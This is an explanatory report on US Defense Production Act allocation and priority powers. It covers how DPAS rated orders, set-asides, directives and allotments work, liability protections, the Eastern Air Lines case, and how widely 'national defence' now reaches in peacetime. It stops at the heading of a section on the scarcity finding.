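# Government powers to allocate industrial resources for national defence and their use in peacetime

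## What an allocation power is and which American law grants it

An allocation power is a government's legal authority to decide how much of a material, service or facility goes to each use, and to require the firms that hold or supply it to comply. Governments have used this power mainly in wartime, to shift metals and other inputs from civilian to military production, though some keep it in force in peacetime. In the United States the power comes from the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began, and has renewed dozens of times since.

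Elemental phosphorus is a current example of a shortage in which the power matters. The United States has only one producer, whose output falls far short of national needs, according to a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures an Adequate Supply of Elemental Phosphorus* (2026). The armed forces need the element for smoke, illumination and incendiary devices, and chipmakers need it for semiconductors, according to the White House's *Executive Order 14387* (2026). Farmers depend on it indirectly, because phosphorus is used to make glyphosate-based weedkillers, which the same firm produces. If the army placed a large new order, the producer could not double its output within a month, so other buyers would get less. In an ordinary market, price would determine which buyers those were. Under an allocation order, an official would decide how many tonnes went to munitions, chips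 and weedkiller, and the producer would have to ship accordingly.

Allocation is easy to confuse with other ways governments get scarce goods. The most similar is the priority order, or rated order, which is a contract or order that a supplier must accept and fill ahead of others. It moves a buyer up the queue but does not divide the supply among buyers. The Hudson Institute's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* recounts that in 2007 Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave mine-resistant vehicles for Iraq a special rating, which put their builders first in line for steel. The rating did not set how much steel anyone else could have.

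That difference matters when too many buyers hold a rating. During the COVID-19 pandemic, more than ten companies with rated orders sought meltblown fabric, a raw material for N95 respirators, at the same time. Health officials described this to Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reported it in its June 2025 review, *Defense Production Act*. A rating puts each of these companies ahead of ordinary customers but does little to determine how supplies are divided among the rated companies. According to GAO, allocation orders are for cases where the market supply is too small to meet defence needs through ratings.

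Requisition goes further than allocation because the government takes the property and pays compensation, whereas an allocation order leaves the goods with the firm and governs their use or sale. A subsidy pays a firm to build or keep capacity, and the firm can turn it down. Price control fixes what sellers may charge but does not determine who gets the goods. Export control restricts sales to foreign buyers, while allocation divides the supply among uses. Export control and allocation can overlap in practice. The President's April 2020 allocation order for protective equipment, for example, was partly meant to stop companies from shipping it abroad.

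### Why a government might not simply pay more

The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* describes the Act's powers as meant for cases where private industry cannot be expected to meet the nation's needs on its own. This is a reason to spend public money but not yet a reason to give companies orders, since the US Treasury can outbid almost anyone.

Governments need allocation powers partly because buying on the open market can take too long. Producers of industrial inputs often sell their output in advance under contract. A government that offers double the price today must still persuade the supplier to break its contracts and pay damages, or buy out the other customers one by one. The DPA removes this obstacle because a supplier is not liable to other customers for failing to supply them as a result of obeying a priority or allocation order. Congress gave the same reason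 in the Act's opening findings, printed in the United States Code's *Defense Production* (2015), where it stated that preparedness requires diverting materials and facilities from ordinary use when the country cannot otherwise meet defence needs "in a timely fashion".

The other part concerns supply that cannot grow in the short run. For example, a plant makes 1,000 tonnes a month, sells all of it to civilian buyers at $100 a tonne, and needs two years to expand. The army wants 300 tonnes. The civilian buyers have few substitutes, so each 10% rise in price cuts their purchases by only 2% of the original amount. To free 300 tonnes, the price has to rise by 150%, to $250. The army then pays $75,000 a month instead of the $30,000 it would have paid at the old price. The civilian buyers pay $175,000 for 700 tonnes, up from $100,000 for 1,000. The plant's revenue rises to two and a half times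 its previous level, while its output stays the same.

An allocation order gets the army its 300 tonnes without the auction, but it doesn't by itself keep the price down. The civilian buyers still have only 700 tonnes to share, and if the plant can charge what it likes, they will bid the price up to the same $250. A price ceiling could prevent that, but the DPA's power to impose ceilings lapsed in 1953. Title I, which contains the allocation power, cannot be used for wage or price control unless Congress authorises it by joint resolution (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). So under present law, speed and certainty of delivery are a much stronger argument for allocation than prices are.

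Price is also a poor way to allocate resources when companies can pass their costs on to the government, which is probably the most common case of this in a war. A missile maker and a shipbuilder that both bill the Pentagon for their costs will each bid whatever it takes, and the higher bidder may not be working on the programme that the military needs first. The government has to rank the programmes anyway, and an allocation records that ranking.

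Economists object that prices already allocate materials, and reflect knowledge that no official has. When phosphorus becomes expensive, farmers who can manage with a different weedkiller switch, while chipmakers, for whom phosphorus may be a small part of the cost of a chip, keep buying it. An official who divides the tonnage has to guess which of them can spare what. A high price also helps to pay for a second plant, draws in imports and brings hidden stocks onto the market. Allocation orders can have the opposite effect, because a firm that expects officials to divert its stock in the next shortage has less reason to hold any.

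The Act has repeatedly drawn complaints of this kind. When President Nixon gave the Trans-Alaska Pipeline priority access to materials in 1974, critics objected that he was forcing firms to supply it "at any price" when they would not otherwise have sold, according to the Hudson Institute. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) also notes a broader criticism, that DPA activities distort markets unnecessarily.

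The weight of the objection depends mostly on how long the shortage lasts. If it lasts two years, the objection is hard to answer, because the remedy is new capacity, which prices or subsidies bring about. An order dividing the phosphorus output still leaves the country with a single producer. If the shortage lasts six weeks, no price can expand a plant in time, and a prompt order may be worthwhile even if it divides the supply inefficiently.

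Congress put a version of this judgement into the statute. Before the President may control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must make a scarcity finding. He must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and that meeting defence needs any other way would dislocate the civilian market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. This hardship is the harm civilians would suffer if defence buyers got their supplies without the controls, as in the example of the 1,000 tonnes.

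### The three surviving parts of the Act

The DPA's models were the First and Second War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942. The second let the President put military contracts ahead of private ones and allocate materials and facilities to fill them. Much of that authority lapsed after 1945, and the Truman administration asked for it back when war broke out in Korea in June 1950. Truman said the new law would let the government "cut down the production of non-essential civilian goods" that used up critical materials.

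The Act of 1950 had seven titles. Four of them expired in 1953: the powers to requisition property, to fix prices and wages, to settle labour disputes, and to control consumer and property credit. Congress enacted the allocation power as part of this wider set of controls, and the power remains in force without those that once dealt with its side effects on prices.

Section 101(a), in Title I of the Defense Production Act, contains both the priority and allocation powers. Its first clause lets the President require firms to accept defence contracts and perform them ahead of others. Its second lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever terms, and to whatever extent, he judges "necessary or appropriate" for the national defence. The term "national defence" now covers far more than the armed forces. The statute's main limit on these powers is a required finding of scarcity,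 which applies only when the President seeks to control the general civilian market. Section 101(c) separately allows priorities and allocations to maximise domestic energy supplies, if the President makes a different set of findings.

Title III lets the government support firms financially by lending to them, guaranteeing their loans, buying or promising to buy their products, subsidising them and installing equipment in their factories. GAO counted 222 Title III investments between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, worth about $3.2 billion in total. The Defense Department made 208 of them. Title III is also the part of the Act that is growing. The Defense Department's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes about $30.4 billion for DPA activities, according to the Congressional Research Service, while Congress has appropriated at least $13.1 billion for them in total since fiscal 2020.

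Title VII contains the general provisions: definitions, the power to survey industry, antitrust protection for certain voluntary agreements between firms, and a reserve of executives whom the government can call up in an emergency. It also contains the Act's sunset clause. The stopgap bill in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moves the clause's expiry date to 11 December 2026.

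When a president "invokes the Defense Production Act", it matters which title he uses, and lately it has usually been Title III. Many of the 2026 announcements drew on a $1 billion fund that Congress created in July 2025. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists some of the spending: $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, up to $425 million for upgrades at 13 coal-fired power plants, and up to $75 million for a coal export terminal in California. A further announcement, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026), offers up to $150 million to refineries. In these cases the government is offering firms money, not telling them whom to supply. In the sharpest recent criticism, *The Defense Production Act*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute,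 Grabow (2026) objects that administrations of both parties have used the Act to subsidise favoured industries. This is an objection to Title III and applies only partly to allocation.

One exception came in March 2026, when the Energy Department ordered the oil company Sable Offshore to resume pumping in California, bypassing state regulators, as the Roosevelt Institute's *Trump Wields the Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels* (2026) describes. Title I is also in daily use, far more than headlines suggest, but almost entirely for its first clause, which covers priority ratings. Agencies placed more than 2.5 million of these ratings between fiscal 2018 and 2024, because the Defense Department routinely puts one on all its procurement contracts. GAO found only one allocation order over the same seven years.

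### Who holds the Title I powers

The statute gives these powers to the President, who has delegated most of them through the White House's *Executive Order 13603* (2012). The order divides the economy by type of resource and gives each department the priority and allocation powers over its own share.

| Department | Resources |
| --- | --- |
| Agriculture | Food, livestock, veterinary and plant health resources; domestic distribution of farm equipment and commercial fertiliser |
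| Energy (with Interior since September 2026) | All forms of energy |
| Health and Human Services | Health resources |
| Transportation | All forms of civil transportation |
| Defense | Water resources |
| Commerce | All other materials, services and facilities, including construction materials |

Commerce has the largest share because it covers everything the list does not name, including most manufactured goods. Its regulation, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS), is the one agencies use most. The Defense Department is by far the biggest user of priority ratings, but its own authority covers only water. It uses authority delegated by Commerce to place ratings on industrial goods.

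Under section 202 of the order, a department may use its powers only to support programmes that a designated secretary has approved in writing as necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. The Secretary of Defense approves military programmes, the Secretary of Energy approves energy programmes, and the Secretary of Homeland Security approves the rest. Commerce could therefore allocate steel for tanks only under a programme that the Secretary of Defense had approved. To control the general civilian market in steel, the Secretary of Commerce would also have to make the scarcity finding and get the President's approval for it.

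This arrangement rests on a presidential order, so a president can change it by signing another. Donald Trump has done so repeatedly in 2026. A March order, the Federal Register's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), let the Energy Department use the special energy powers of section 101(c) independently of the Commerce Department. A September order with the same title, the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026), added the Interior Department and let it act independently too. Energy disputes between the Interior and Energy Departments go first to the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body.

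Phosphorus already had a separate order, issued in February. The White House's *Promoting the National Defense by Ensuring an Adequate Supply of Elemental Phosphorus* gives the Title I powers over phosphorus and glyphosate-based herbicides to the Secretary of Agriculture, although an industrial chemical would ordinarily fall to Commerce. The Secretary of Agriculture is to determine nationwide priorities and allocations in consultation with the Secretary of War, the administration's name for the Secretary of Defense, and can therefore divide phosphorus output between shells and herbicides.

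## How priority orders and allocation orders work

Most firms encounter the Title I powers as a code on a purchase order. Defense Department contractors pass the ratings on their contracts down to their suppliers, and a company that makes valves or circuit boards may fill rated orders for years without dealing with the Commerce Department. Few firms operating today have received an allocation order, which Commerce officials would write for a particular shortage. For industrial goods, the DPAS regulation (15 CFR Part 700) governs both types of order.

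GAO's count for fiscal years 2018 to 2024 averages more than 350,000 rated orders a year, and is the latest official count that covers a definite period. *DPAS for the Contractor*, an undated set of slides from the Pentagon's contract managers, DCMA, gives a figure of about 300,000 a year for the Defense Department. The Defense Logistics Agency's *The Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* puts the number of rated orders that agency manages at more than 300,000 in 2026, but doesn't say how many are new each year. These figures exclude the additional orders that contractors send to their own suppliers to fill the agencies' orders.

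### What makes an order rated

A rating consists of a symbol and a programme code. The symbol, DO or DX, sets the order's rank. DO orders take priority over unrated orders, and DX orders take priority over both. The code shows which programme the order supports, such as A1 for aircraft, A3 for ships or A7 for electronic and communications equipment. It does not affect rank, so a DO order for a radar set and a DO order for a warship have equal priority.

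The Pentagon keeps the DX rating for its most urgent work. Very few programmes hold it, and the vast majority of defence contracts carry DO, according to *Defense Production Act (DPA) Title I*, a summary for industry by NDIA, a defence trade association. Sharing a rating causes little trouble while rated orders make up a modest part of a plant's output. Once they fill the plant, the rating no longer helps its managers choose between them.

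Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2016), a rated order must contain four things: the rating, a required delivery date, the signature of someone with authority to place rated orders, and a statement that the order is certified for national defence use and that the supplier must follow the regulation. "As soon as possible" does not qualify as a delivery date, because the scheduling rules depend on comparing dates. When a government contract runs for years and provides for deliveries from time to time, each later purchase order needs its own delivery date and counts as rated from the day the supplier receives it.

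A supplier has good reason to check that an order contains all four required elements before delaying other customers' orders to fill it. An order that lacks any of them is unrated, according to the Department of Commerce's *Processing Defense Priorities and Allocation System (DPAS) Rated Orders* (2025), a one-page guide for firms. A supplier that treats such an order as rated has no protection if its other customers sue over late deliveries, even if the buyer left out the element by mistake.

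### Accepting and refusing a rated order

A supplier's basic duty is to accept every rated order and fill it, whatever else it has already agreed to do, so a rating moves the buyer up the queue. The supplier may not charge more or impose stiffer terms for rated work than for comparable unrated work. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the system for the Commerce Department, confirms in *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) that the supplier need not offer a discount either.

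The supplier must answer a DO order in writing within fifteen working days and a DX order within ten, giving reasons if it refuses. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) allows shorter limits for emergencies. The buyer can demand an answer in as little as six hours if an emergency such as a hurricane has already struck, or twelve if it is still approaching, but must state the time limit in the order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulations* (2014) provided for such orders when it extended the system to homeland security and emergency preparedness.

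A supplier that cannot meet a rated order's delivery date must reject the order, state the earliest date it can meet, and offer to accept the order for that date. It cannot reject a rated order because it is busy with unrated work, or a DX order because it is busy with DO orders. But it must reject a DO order whose delivery date would interfere with any rated order it has already accepted, and a DX order that would interfere with an earlier DX order. If it receives several orders of the same rank on one day and cannot fill them all, it accepts those with the earliest delivery dates.

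Among orders of equal rank, the one accepted first is usually filled first. A missile programme that orders late waits behind a less urgent programme that ordered early, unless the missile order has a higher rating or an official intervenes.

Section 700.13 then lists five cases in which a supplier may refuse if it wants to, provided that it doesn't discriminate among customers. The current wording, in CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, comes to this:

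- The buyer is unwilling or unable to meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The supplier does not sell the item or perform the service.
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
- The buyer makes the item or performs the service itself. This ground is not available against the US government.
- Filling the order would break another Commerce Department rule or order under the same laws.

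The exemption for things a firm does not supply limits what a priority order can require. A rating can put the army's order for pumps ahead of a company's other pump orders, but on a plain reading it cannot make the company start building compressors.

A few sales are enough to weaken the exemption for goods that a firm makes for its own use. Suppose a chemical company made 1,000 tonnes of a solvent over two years, used 950 itself and sold 50. It would then have to accept rated orders for up to 50 tonnes or 5% of its production, whichever is greater. Both exemptions matter for AI companies because they build many things that they never sell.

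### Scheduling, suppliers and collisions

A supplier that accepts a rated order has to rearrange its schedule only if it could not otherwise meet the required date. The regulation gives the example of a DO order due on 3 June and a DX order due on 15 July. If the supplier can finish both on time, it leaves the DO order where it is. If it can't, the higher-rated DX order goes first. When necessary, the supplier must also divert goods from unrated customers to a rated order, even if those goods are finished and waiting for dispatch.

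When accepted orders of equal rank conflict, the supplier fills them in order of their required delivery dates. If the dates are the same, it starts with the order it received first. Neither rule depends on which order matters more to the armed forces.

The supplier also has to pass the rating down. A firm with a DO-A3 order for a ship's navigation system must use a DO-A3 rating to buy the semiconductors that go into it. The chip distributor does the same with its own supplier, and so on down the chain. Each of these orders needs all four elements. The duty covers packaging, services other than employment, and the spare parts and supplies that keep the production line running. The rating is optional for small purchases if the goods will arrive on time without it. The limit for a small purchase is $125,000 or half of the government's threshold for simplified purchases, whichever is greater.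 The Bureau of Industry and Security raised the dollar figure from $75,000 in 2024.

If a firm can't buy the parts in time, it must use its own stock. It then has ninety days to place a rated order to replace what it used. The replacement order can carry only a DO rating, even if the stock went into a DX order.

A contractor cannot use the rating it has received for every purchase. It needs separate permission to rate an order for production machinery or a factory extension, and an official action by the Commerce Department to rate orders for eight bulk materials, among them raw copper, sand, gravel and waste paper. The limit on machinery is probably the more important one. A rating extends easily to everything that goes into the finished product, but not to the equipment that would let the plant make more, so by default priority orders only redistribute existing output.

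Ratings have no legal force outside the United States. The Defense Department has arrangements with sixteen countries, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, under which it can request priority delivery from their companies. Canada has a separate arrangement. Anyone in the United States who orders from a Canadian supplier for an approved programme should say that the goods are for a rated order, and the supplier can then seek authority to place rated orders for American inputs.

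When the rules produce an unworkable result, or none at all, officials can step in to resolve problems with a particular order. This is called special priorities assistance. *Special Priorities Assistance*, in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations, sets out the procedure. A firm working on a Defense Department order goes first to the officer who administers the contract. If the agency can't solve the problem, it may refer the case to the Commerce Department. The applicant must show that the need is urgent and that it has made a reasonable effort to solve the problem itself.

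Officials can help by finding a supplier, checking whether an order is as urgent as the buyer claims, or deciding which of two rated orders goes first. They can also authorise a rating for an item that the regulation does not normally cover, such as production equipment. In some cases they can let a contractor start placing rated orders before the government has awarded the main contract, though the contractor bears the cost if the government never awards it. They may refuse to help a firm that wants a lower price, an advantage over a competitor, or delivery before it needs the goods.

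Commerce can record a new schedule in a letter of understanding if everyone agrees to it, or issue a directive if they don't. A directive takes precedence over DX, DO and unrated orders unless it provides otherwise. Directives are also one type of allocation order.

All of this deals with one order at a time, so it suits a single late shipment of castings much better than a general shortage. In a shortage, officials would have to rule separately on hundreds of orders, and each ruling would change the position of the next applicant.

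### Set-asides, directives and allotments

eCFR's *Allocation Actions* sets out two situations in which Commerce may use allocation. In the first, as GAO noted, supply is too small for ratings to meet defence needs. In the second, ratings could meet those needs but would cause a severe and prolonged disruption in supplies for the ordinary economy. Allocation is the harsher power for the firm that receives an order, but it can be the milder one for civilian buyers, because rated orders have no upper limit and an allocation can set one.

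A set-aside, one of the three types of allocation order, makes a firm reserve materials, services or capacity for rated orders it has not yet received. For example, a steel mill might have to keep 15% of next quarter's rolling time free. This is the main thing ratings cannot do, because a rating applies only to an existing order.

A directive requires a firm to take or refrain from a stated action. It can order the firm to stop or cut production of an item, stop using certain materials or facilities, or divert them to another purpose. It is the most flexible of the three and, for the firm, the least predictable.

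The regulation defines an allotment as the maximum quantity of an item authorised "for a specific use to promote the national defense". This could mean a limit on a defence use, such as so many tonnes of titanium for one aircraft programme, or a limit on any use that officials impose to promote the national defence. If the narrower reading is right, Commerce would have to limit civilian use by directive. The firm would ship the same quantities in either case, so the doubt matters more to the official drafting the order than to the firm.

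Before issuing any of these orders, Commerce must prepare a plan that contains the written determination that the programme promotes the national defence and explains what has gone wrong and what the allocation should achieve. The plan also lists the affected items and suppliers, gives the percentages or quantities for each purpose, and sets out the expected effect on the civilian market and any steps to reduce it. If the action would control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, Commerce also needs the scarcity finding.

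Commerce may not use allocation to ration goods at the retail level. It must also spread the burden fairly among suppliers, so that none has to give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. If officials need to reserve 1,000 units from an industry with one plant making 1,000 a month and another making 3,000, a proportional split would take 250 from the smaller plant and 750 from the larger. Taking all 1,000 from the smaller plant would leave the larger one with the whole civilian market.

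The order must describe the required action in detail, including how it relates to DX, DO and unrated orders received before and after it. It must give calendar dates for the start and end. An order sent directly to a firm names the firm and carries an official's signature. Commerce can also bind a whole class of firms by publishing an order in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

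A firm has far less room to refuse an allocation order than a rated order, because the allocation rules have no list of optional grounds for refusal like the one in section 700.13. The firm must accept the order and comply. If it can't comply in full, it must notify Commerce immediately, explain how much it can do, and do that much until Commerce changes or cancels the order. It may not raise its prices for the goods covered or change its terms. It also can't avoid an order by keeping deliveries within the company, because the regulation treats a delivery to a subsidiary, or from one division to another, like a delivery to an outside customer.

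The firm can ask for an adjustment or exception, as it can with rated orders. It must show either that the order causes it exceptional hardship that others in its position do not generally suffer, or that the result is contrary to the intent of the law. Commerce has 25 working days to respond. If it refuses, the firm has 45 days to appeal to the Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, who may grant an informal hearing and must decide within a "reasonable time". The firm must obey the order in the meantime unless Commerce grants relief in writing, so a three-month allocation could easily end before the appeal is decided.

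### One plant under both systems

Suppose a plant makes 1,000 units a month. It holds DX orders for 100 units, DO orders for 300 and unrated orders for 700, all due by the end of this month. The orders total 1,100 units, so 100 units will be late.

Under ratings alone, the plant fills the 100 DX and 300 DO units and has 600 left for its unrated customers, 100 fewer than they ordered. The regulation does not specify which of them must wait. The plant decides, subject to its contracts, and will probably favour its largest or oldest customers.

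Suppose Commerce orders the plant to set aside 250 units for rated orders beyond those it already has. The plant still fills the existing 400 units of rated orders and holds 250 in reserve. That leaves 350 for unrated customers, who must wait for another 350 instead of 100. If Commerce instead sets a ceiling of 400 units on commercial use, unrated customers get 400 and wait for 300, and the remaining 200 units have no assigned buyer.

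| | Ordered | Ratings alone | With 250-unit set-aside | With 400-unit commercial ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DX | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DO | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Unrated | 700 | 600 | 350 | 400 |
| Reserved or without a buyer | – | 0 | 250 | 200 |
| Unrated units that wait | – | 100 | 350 | 300 |

The set-aside figures depend on whether the order lets the plant count its existing rated orders towards the 250. If it did, the plant would already have 400 and the set-aside would change nothing. The regulation therefore requires an allocation order to state how it relates to orders already received.

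The set-aside takes 250 units from civilian customers, mainly so that the armed forces can get their orders sooner. Suppose the army places a DO order for 250 units on the last day of the month and wants them immediately. Under ratings alone, the plant has already shipped everything it made, so it must refuse that date and offer the earliest one it can meet, a little over a week later at about 33 units a day. Under the set-aside, it can ship the units the same day if it has already built and kept them. Saving a week may not be worth the disruption, but if each unit took six months to make, the set-aside could save most of six months. If the rated order never comes, civilian customers have waited without any benefit to the armed forces, and the allocation rules do not provide for paying the plant for the capacity it kept free.

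Unlike the set-aside, the ceiling limits commercial buyers without reserving anything for other buyers. The plant could make the 200 spare units for stock, sell them to any rated buyer, or leave them unmade. Leaving them unmade would suit officials who mainly wanted to save the metal for another factory. The ceiling also doesn't guarantee civilian customers any units. If DO orders rose from 300 to 600, rated work would take 700 units and leave 300 for commercial use, well under the limit. If Commerce imposed both the set-aside and the ceiling, the set-aside would already hold commercial sales to 350, so the ceiling would have no effect.

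A different limit could protect the civilian customers. Suppose DO orders rise to 900 units. Together with the 100 DX units, they would take up the plant's whole capacity, and every customer with an unrated order would have to wait, perhaps including a hospital or a power company. An allotment that held the DO programmes to 500 units would leave 400 for everyone else, but the government would then have to decide which DO programmes would get less than they needed.

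### Hoarding, penalties and other customers

Buyers tend to stock up during shortages, which makes the shortages worse. Section 102 of the Act therefore forbids anyone to accumulate designated materials beyond the reasonable demands of business, personal or home consumption, or to accumulate them for resale above prevailing market prices. The ban applies only to materials the President has designated, so a manufacturer that builds up five years' worth of copper does not violate the section unless copper has been designated.

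The DPAS contains a related rule for defence contractors that applies without a designation. They may not use a rating to get an item earlier than they need it, or to get more of it than they need unless the supplier's minimum quantity is larger. If a contractor's own rated order is no longer in effect, the contractor must cancel the rated orders it placed to fill that order, or remove their ratings.

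Wilfully violating Title I of the Defense Production Act is a crime. The maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both, according to the section of the Act quoted in contractor guidance from FEMA, the federal emergency agency. The 2016 edition of the regulation listed maximum penalties of a $50,000 fine and three years in prison under the Selective Service Act, a separate law that also gives the government priority powers. The 2024 amendment removed the Defense Production Act's penalty figures from the regulation, which now refers readers to the Act's penalty sections.

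A $10,000 fine is small beside most defence contracts, so for a large company the threat of prison and the other remedies probably matter more. The government can ask a court for an injunction compelling the firm to comply. It can also audit the firm, inspect its premises, and summon its staff to testify under oath. Firms must keep records of their rated transactions for at least three years. An honest mistake is not a crime, but Commerce can write to the firm specifying a correction, and may treat a failure to make that correction as wilful.

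A firm that obeys an order can face claims from its other customers. The 100 unrated units in the example are owed under contracts, and some of those contracts will have penalties for late delivery. Section 707 of the Act protects the supplier from liability for anything that results "directly or indirectly from compliance with a rule, regulation, or order" under the Act, even if a court later holds the order invalid. Without that last protection, a supplier would have to judge the legality of every order before obeying, and would face a lawsuit from one side or the other if it judged wrongly.

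Section 707 protects only the supplier. The customer whose goods went elsewhere bears the loss, and the section gives it no claim against anyone.

Section 707 also has no expiry date, unlike most of the Act, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* notes, so it stays in force when Congress lets the rest lapse. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts or add ratings to unrated ones, but existing contracts continue, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The firm thinks agencies could arguably even place new rated orders under framework contracts that they had rated before the lapse.

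### How informal a government demand may be

Section 707 covers compliance with an order. The leading case on what happens when officials make a request without issuing an order is *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corporation* (1976), which arose from the Vietnam War. Judge Ainsworth wrote the opinion for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court.

Eastern had agreed in the mid-1960s to buy 99 jets from Douglas Aircraft for roughly half a billion dollars. Ninety arrived late, by about 80 days on average and 7,426 days in all. Douglas, which had merged with McDonnell in 1967, blamed the delays on the war. Between 1966 and 1968 the government pressed the aviation industry to put military projects ahead of civilian ones. Sometimes it used written directives and ratings under the Act, but often it got the same result through informal requests, or "jawboning". McDonnell Douglas argued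 that its subcontractors had complied with these requests and so delivered airliner parts late.

Besides the statute, the company could point to its contracts, which excused delays that were beyond its control and not its fault, including delays from government acts or priorities, according to Quimbee's *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. v. McDonnell Douglas Corp*, a case summary for law students. But the trial judge ruled that the only government demands that could excuse delay were written orders that complied with the procurement regulations, and the jury could not consider evidence of anything less formal. The jury found that none of the 7,426 days of delay was excusable, and Eastern won a judgment of about $24.6 million.

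The Fifth Circuit reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial. It rejected the rule that only formal written orders counted, along with several of the judge's other rulings. Suppliers could therefore rely on informal government priorities to excuse delay if they could prove the priorities had caused it.

There is a good argument for protecting suppliers who comply with informal requests. In a fast military build-up, officials want suppliers to respond to a telephone call. If only written orders protected suppliers, a firm that acted on a call would have to pay damages it could have avoided by insisting on a written order. Officials would also have to issue thousands of formal orders for things they could otherwise get by asking.

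Eastern's argument also has merit. A loose standard for government demands makes it easier for a badly run supplier to blame the government for delays it caused itself. A customer can read a written order and see which goods it covers, but cannot check a conversation between an official and a subcontractor. Douglas had other troubles at the time, including strikes, labour shortages and a cash crisis that drove it into the merger. When Douglas first blamed the war for late deliveries, in January 1966, Eastern replied that some of the slippage "really should have been avoidable".

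The decision let McDonnell Douglas put its evidence to a jury but did not give it immunity. A supplier in the same position today would still have to connect each delay to a particular government demand, years after the event and possibly through several layers of subcontractors. It would also face the Commerce Department's 2025 guidance, under which an order with a missing element is unrated and brings no protection. The guidance does not overrule the Fifth Circuit, but a supplier that receives an informal request can ask the official to rate it. If the supplier goes ahead without asking, the 1976 decision only partly removes the risk.

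## When the powers may be used in peacetime and what limits them

Title I of the Defense Production Act does not require a war, although the demands on McDonnell Douglas and its suppliers came during one. Under section 101(a), the President may use the priority and allocation powers without first declaring an emergency, whenever he considers it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense".

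Other parts of the Act make it hard to argue that the section applies only in emergencies. Title III requires the President to make a series of determinations before the government guarantees a loan, unless he or Congress has declared a national emergency. Title I has no such wording. Since 2009, section 101(d) has also required the agencies that hold Title I powers to issue rules for using them "under both emergency and nonemergency conditions". Under the statement of policy in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, agencies should likewise assess industry's capacity in peacetime as well as in emergencies.

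The standard is also low, because an order can be "appropriate" even if it is merely useful. If the President could act only when it was "necessary", a firm could argue that the government had other ways to get what it wanted.

A court would probably not examine the President's judgement closely. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court considered a law that let the director of the CIA dismiss an employee whenever he "shall deem" it necessary or advisable in the country's interests. The Court held that this wording gave judges no standard for reviewing the decision itself, although the employee could still argue that the dismissal violated the Constitution. Section 101(a) also uses the word "deem". A firm challenging an allocation order would therefore do better to argue that the order falls outside the statute, or that officials skipped a required finding, than that the President misjudged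 what national defence required.

A few limits apply no matter how great the need. The priority power does not cover employment contracts, so the President cannot use it to move welders from one shipyard to another. He cannot use the Act to ration gasoline among classes of end-users without congressional approval. Only the President, or a cabinet-level official he designates, may require a firm to help produce chemical or biological warfare capabilities.

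### What counts as national defence

Because the test of need is so weak, the reach of Title I depends mainly on how section 702 defines national defence. The original 1950 definition covered the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission, other agencies substantially concerned with defence, and military aid to allies. Congress narrowed it to a list of programmes in 1953 and has added to the list ever since. The table also includes two energy provisions that widened the Act's purpose without changing the definition.

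| Year | Amending act | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1953 | Defense Production Act Amendments | Military and atomic energy production or construction, military aid to foreign nations, stockpiling and directly related activity |
| 1970 | Public Law 91–379 | Adds space |
| 1975 | Energy Policy and Conservation Act | Creates a separate energy power in section 101(c) |
| 1980 | Energy Security Act | Designates energy as a strategic and critical material |
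| 1992 | Defense Production Act Amendments | The definition has "energy" in place of "atomic energy" |
| 1994 | National Defense Authorization Act for 1995 | Adds emergency preparedness under the Stafford Act, the main disaster relief law |
| 2003 | Defense Production Act Reauthorization | Adds the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure |
| 2009 | Defense Production Act Reauthorization | Adds homeland security, and critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations |

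The last three changes extended the powers to most civilian emergencies. The Stafford Act provisions on emergency preparedness include measures taken before a hazard strikes, so officials can rate an order for generators or water pumps without waiting for a declared disaster. Critical infrastructure covers any physical or computer system whose loss would debilitate national security, which here includes "national economic security" and public health or safety. A power grid, a port or a payments network could qualify.

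Congress also changed its stated reasons for the Act, according to the notes in *50 USC Ch. 55*. In 1955 it added that the country had to prepare in advance so that full mobilisation would take less time. In 1980 it added the danger of losing supplies of strategic materials, including energy. The current findings, from 2009, list natural disasters and terrorism alongside military conflict.

Critics of the Act think the definition has lost its meaning. Grabow calls it "ever-expanding" and blames it for turning a law for wartime mobilisation into a general tool of economic intervention. In *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, the environmental lawyer Dan Farber (2026) points out that the Act's findings call for more reliance on solar, wind, geothermal and biomass energy. A president who favoured renewables could therefore cite the same Act that the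 present administration has used for coal and gas. Farber suggests that a truly socialist president could find it useful too.

The findings grant no powers, and Congress made every change in the table, so presidents who use Title I for a hurricane or a damaged power grid are doing what Congress allowed. The problem is more that "energy production" and "critical infrastructure" cover large parts of the ordinary economy, even without an emergency. The definition still has some limits. According to the Congressional Research Service, a Senate bill, S. 3600, would add housing to it, so the bill's sponsors apparently do not think the present wording clearly covers ordinary homes.

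### The scarcity finding, clause by clause

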